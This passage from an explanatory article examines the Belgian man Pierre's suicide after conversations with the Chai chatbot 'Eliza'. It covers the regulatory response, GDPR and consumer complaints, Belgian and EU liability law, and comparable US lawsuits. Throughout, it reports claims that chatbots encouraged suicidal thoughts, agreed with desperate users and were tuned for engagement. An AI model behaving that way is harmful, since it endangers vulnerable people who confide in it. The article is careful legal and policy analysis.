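The full timestamped logs would help most. They would show whether Pierre or the chatbot first brought up death, and whether his messages became darker after particular replies or were dark from the start. They would also show how often the chatbot gave him a sensible answer, and how soon after the last message he died. A short gap would make it more likely that the exchange affected when he died, but would not settle whether he would have died later anyway.

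His medical records could contain the answers to VRT's questions about psychosis and medication, and show why he was in the emergency department. If they recorded an earlier suicide attempt, its date would probably show which of the two readings of the last exchange is right.

The third source is the people who knew him. A psychosocial autopsy reconstructs the months before a suicide from what relatives remember. The Dutch suicide-prevention organisation 113 used this method for 110 deaths, as its *Factsheet psychosociale autopsie* (2024) explains. Close relatives filled in a questionnaire, and researchers also interviewed them if the death was no more than three years old. Researchers studying Pierre's death would want to ask Claire, his colleagues, his friends and his psychiatrist about the weeks just before he found the app. His death is now older than 113's limit for interviews, and memories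 of those weeks will have faded, but the logs, if the family kept them, are as informative as they were in 2023.

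## Who was asked to answer for the death, and what followed?

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, spoke with Pierre's family about a week before the case became public. On 28 March 2023, when La Libre published its interview with Claire, he called the death a serious precedent and issued a press release. In it, according to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he wrote that it was essential to establish which responsibilities "may have led to this kind of event". He added that no technology could let content publishers escape their own responsibility. He also announced a working group to propose changes to the AI Act, the artificial intelligence law the EU was then negotiating.

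In the published extracts, Michel does not say that Chai caused the death. The phrase "may have led" left open whether it did, and a company can be responsible for selling an unsafe product even if the product made no difference to a particular customer.

*Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* reports that Michel called for an investigation, but its only evidence is his sentence about responsibilities. The article also wrongly credits Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the original ELIZA in 1966, with creating GPT-J. Belga and The Brussels Times covered Michel's statement without mentioning any request to the police, a prosecutor or a regulator. The paraphrase has some basis, since identifying responsibilities requires looking into what happened. But the only body Michel is known to have set up was the working group, which was to study a draft law.

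### The push to change the AI Act

The draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk, banning those with an "unacceptable" risk, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones and requiring much less of the rest. De Ketelaere told Lovens that chatbots belonged in one of the top two groups. She argued that drug companies have to test a new treatment for side effects before they sell it, while chatbot makers were doing the opposite. She also wanted awareness campaigns for doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists. Such campaigns could matter in a case like this one, because Pierre occasionally saw a psychiatrist, and nobody has reported whether the psychiatrist knew about Eliza.

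In the same week, about fifty Belgian academics urged EU governments and members of the European Parliament to strengthen the Act, as Lovens reported. Their appeal was separate from the much better-known American open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in work on the most powerful AI systems.

Michel was still talking about Pierre ten weeks later. On 7 June 2023 he answered questions in the justice committee of the Belgian parliament, where a member had asked him about ChatGPT and privacy. Michel brought up the death himself. The full transcript, in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Compte rendu intégral* (2023), has him saying that he had met the family, that their story had affected him deeply and that it highlighted the dark side of uncontrolled AI. He could therefore understand the call for a pause. (The French summary printed beside his Dutch answer leaves all of this out,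 so anyone who read only the summary would think he had dropped the subject.)

That day, Michel proposed reopening the debate on the AI Act's risk levels in the coming talks with the European Parliament. EU governments had agreed their position on the Act six months earlier, before they had taken ChatGPT into account. He had also proposed a European agency for algorithms, which would check that apps work properly and that users get full information about them. He did not mention Chai, or the complaint about it that had been with Belgium's data protection authority since April.

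The EU adopted neither idea. The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not list companion chatbots among its high-risk systems. The EU set up an AI Office inside the European Commission instead of a separate agency for algorithms.

### Two complaints against Chai

De Ketelaere and Dewitte, the KU Leuven researcher who had spoken to Le Soir, turned to existing law instead. They complained to the data protection authority on 15 April 2023. The Safe AI Companion Collective sent a second complaint to the economy ministry on 3 June. The group's *About us* page lists four members: De Ketelaere, Dewitte, the privacy auditor Thomas Ghys and the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha.

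Dewitte explained in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that Chai was chosen over other companies because it left the users who built its chatbots to do much of the work of making them safe, and rewarded those users for engagement. Chai published a ranking of its most popular characters, based partly on the average length of their conversations.

The first complaint relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023), in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, made these main accusations:

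- Chai had no valid consent, or any other clear legal basis, for using what people told its chatbots.
- Its privacy policy was hopelessly vague. It used words like "may" 68 times and gave no fixed period after which Chai would delete users' data.
- Chai did not check ages, although Rialan had told a newspaper that its users were mostly teenagers. In one test, a chatbot carried on as before when the user claimed to be 13.
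- The app sent advertising companies details such as the phone's exact location and battery level without asking the user.
- Chai did not appear to have assessed the risks of its chatbots before releasing them.

The complaint raised Pierre's death under the last point. The GDPR requires companies to consider risks of physical and moral harm as well as loss of privacy. The complaint referred to a suicide "encouraged by the chatbot" and described Chai's crisis message as an apparently ineffective patch. It asked the authority to investigate, restrict Chai's use of personal data at least temporarily, impose a fine and work with regulators in other countries.

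Data protection law is an odd tool for dealing with a death, and most of this complaint would stand if Pierre had never used the app. That was also its main advantage, because the authority could penalise Chai for having no legal basis for its data processing without deciding why Pierre died.

The second complaint used Belgian consumer law, which requires companies to sell products that are safe in normal or foreseeable use. Safe AI Companion Collective's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) argued that Chai's app did not meet this requirement, and that it was misleading to offer chatbots as friends without warning people what the chatbots might write. It asked the ministry to open an investigation.

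According to this document, the chatbot "contributed to a suicide by encouraging suicidal thoughts and actions". The English version is an informal translation, so the exact verb may not be reliable, but "contributed" is more careful than most of the headlines. The only evidence given for the claim is press coverage. De Ketelaere had put the family in touch with La Libre, and Dewitte was one of the most widely quoted commentators on the case, so the complaints don't independently confirm what the newspapers reported.

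The collective also wrote that no documentation of Chai's systems seemed to be available. This was too strong, because Irvine and colleagues had published a paper in March on how the app chose its replies.

The outcome of the two complaints is unclear. The Safe AI Companion Collective's website mentions both without giving a result, and there is no sign of a published decision on Chai by the data protection authority. The lack of a published decision doesn't mean that the authority rejected the complaint, since an authority can close a file without announcing it.

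Italy's case against Replika, one of Chai's competitors, shows that the GDPR can be applied to companion apps. Italy's data protection authority opened the case on its own initiative after reading press reports, and eventually fined the company behind the app, according to the EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*. (The EDPB is the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities.) Dewitte thought Italy's earlier ban on Replika had changed little about how the app worked.

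### What the AI Act requires now

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems whose manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break this rule without intending harm.

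The ban's phrase "would not otherwise have made" raises the same but-for question, so a regulator who tried to apply the ban to Pierre's case would lack the same evidence.

The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Despair about the climate is not on that list, but a serious mental illness might count as a disability, so Pierre's unknown medical history would matter here too.

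Another rule, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. VBB (2026), a newsletter on Belgian business law, reported that the European Commission had published guidelines on these transparency duties. The rule would probably have done little for Pierre, because he had told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot and still came to believe that it could save the planet.

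The stricter requirements for high-risk systems include risk management and testing before release. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes little difference to an ordinary companion app, which isn't on the high-risk list.

### What a Belgian court would ask

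A family that sues a company in Belgium for negligence has to prove a fault, damage and a causal link between them. The link exists if the damage would not have happened as it did without the fault. The Civil Code's current liability rules, in force since January 2025, state this test explicitly, and the courts already applied essentially the same one when Pierre died.

Claire's statement that Pierre would still be alive without Eliza comes very close to this legal test. The collective's claim that the chatbot "contributed" is weaker and might not be enough to meet it. Pierre's earlier distress would not by itself defeat a claim, because a death can have several necessary conditions.

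Proving it would still be hard. The court would compare what happened with what would have happened if Chai had behaved properly. If Chai's fault was leaving out a crisis message, Pierre's family would have to prove that he would have lived if he had used the same app with a crisis message, not just that he would have lived without the app.

Belgian courts also normally require a reasonable degree of certainty about causation, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". In the invented example where an exposure raised the risk of suicide from 1% to 4%, 75% of the deaths among exposed people would not have happened without it, but a Belgian judge might well find that insufficient. Courts can sometimes award partial damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. This would fit better with the argument that Eliza failed to help Pierre than with the argument that it drove him to his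 death.

Another problem is that the company holds most of the technical evidence. In a master's thesis at the University of Liège, *Les systèmes d’intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, Meunier (2026) concludes that people can still sue AI companies for negligence but have great difficulty proving their claims because AI systems are so opaque. The EU planned a directive to make such lawsuits easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

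### The new rules on defective products

Another route is product liability, where the injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Belgium has had such rules since 1991, and legal scholars there did not seem to dispute that these rules cover AI products, according to a report on Belgian liability law (Association Henri Capitant, 2025).

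The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (UE) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly covers software as a product and makes several other changes that matter for chatbots.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. EleutherAI could probably rely on this exemption for GPT-J, but a company that builds a commercial app on such a model cannot.

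Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. Someone who became seriously ill while using a chatbot but survived could therefore make a claim.

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. In a case like Pierre's, the evidence could reveal which version of the chatbot he used and whether it had a reward model. The company can ask for evidence too, and would presumably want the medical records.

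If a product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

These rules would help a bereaved family considerably, but they wouldn't settle the dispute over prior distress. A judge would have to decide whether suicide is a typical result of, for example, a chatbot repeatedly agreeing with a desperate person. The company would then try to rebut the presumption with the person's psychiatric history.

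Chai might also argue that the chatbot's words are not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product because it had printed bad health advice. But a chatbot's replies are produced by the software itself, which Chai tuned to be engaging, while a newspaper prints advice that somebody else wrote. It seems more reasonable to me to treat harmful replies as a defect in the software than as a kind of newspaper column, though a court could disagree.

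None of this applies to the Eliza that Pierre used. The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Altius' *The new Product Liability Directive*. An older app could come under the new rules if its maker changes it substantially after that date.

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by the same day, and Belgium has been slow to do so. Its government approved a preliminary draft bill on 18 July 2026, according to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Transposition de la directive européenne relative à la responsabilité* (2026). Vandenbussche and Hambückers (2026), in *Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive*, called this the country's first formal step and noted that the draft largely mirrored the directive and could still change. There was no sign of a finished law in early December.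 If Belgium misses the deadline, people generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing Belgian law in line with it as far as they can.

### The same dispute in American courts

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in California in August 2025. Adam had died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family's lawyer said the death followed "months of encouragement from ChatGPT", according to Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert*.

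In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Raine had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These are a defendant's claims, not a court's findings, and even if they are all true, ChatGPT could still have worsened a vulnerable teenager's distress. Similarly, Pierre's two years of distress don't show that Eliza was harmless. The lawyers in the Raine case have long chat records to examine, while the public has seen only a few lines of Pierre's chats.

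In an earlier case in Florida, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after using Character.AI, a companion app. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including those that treated the app as a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.
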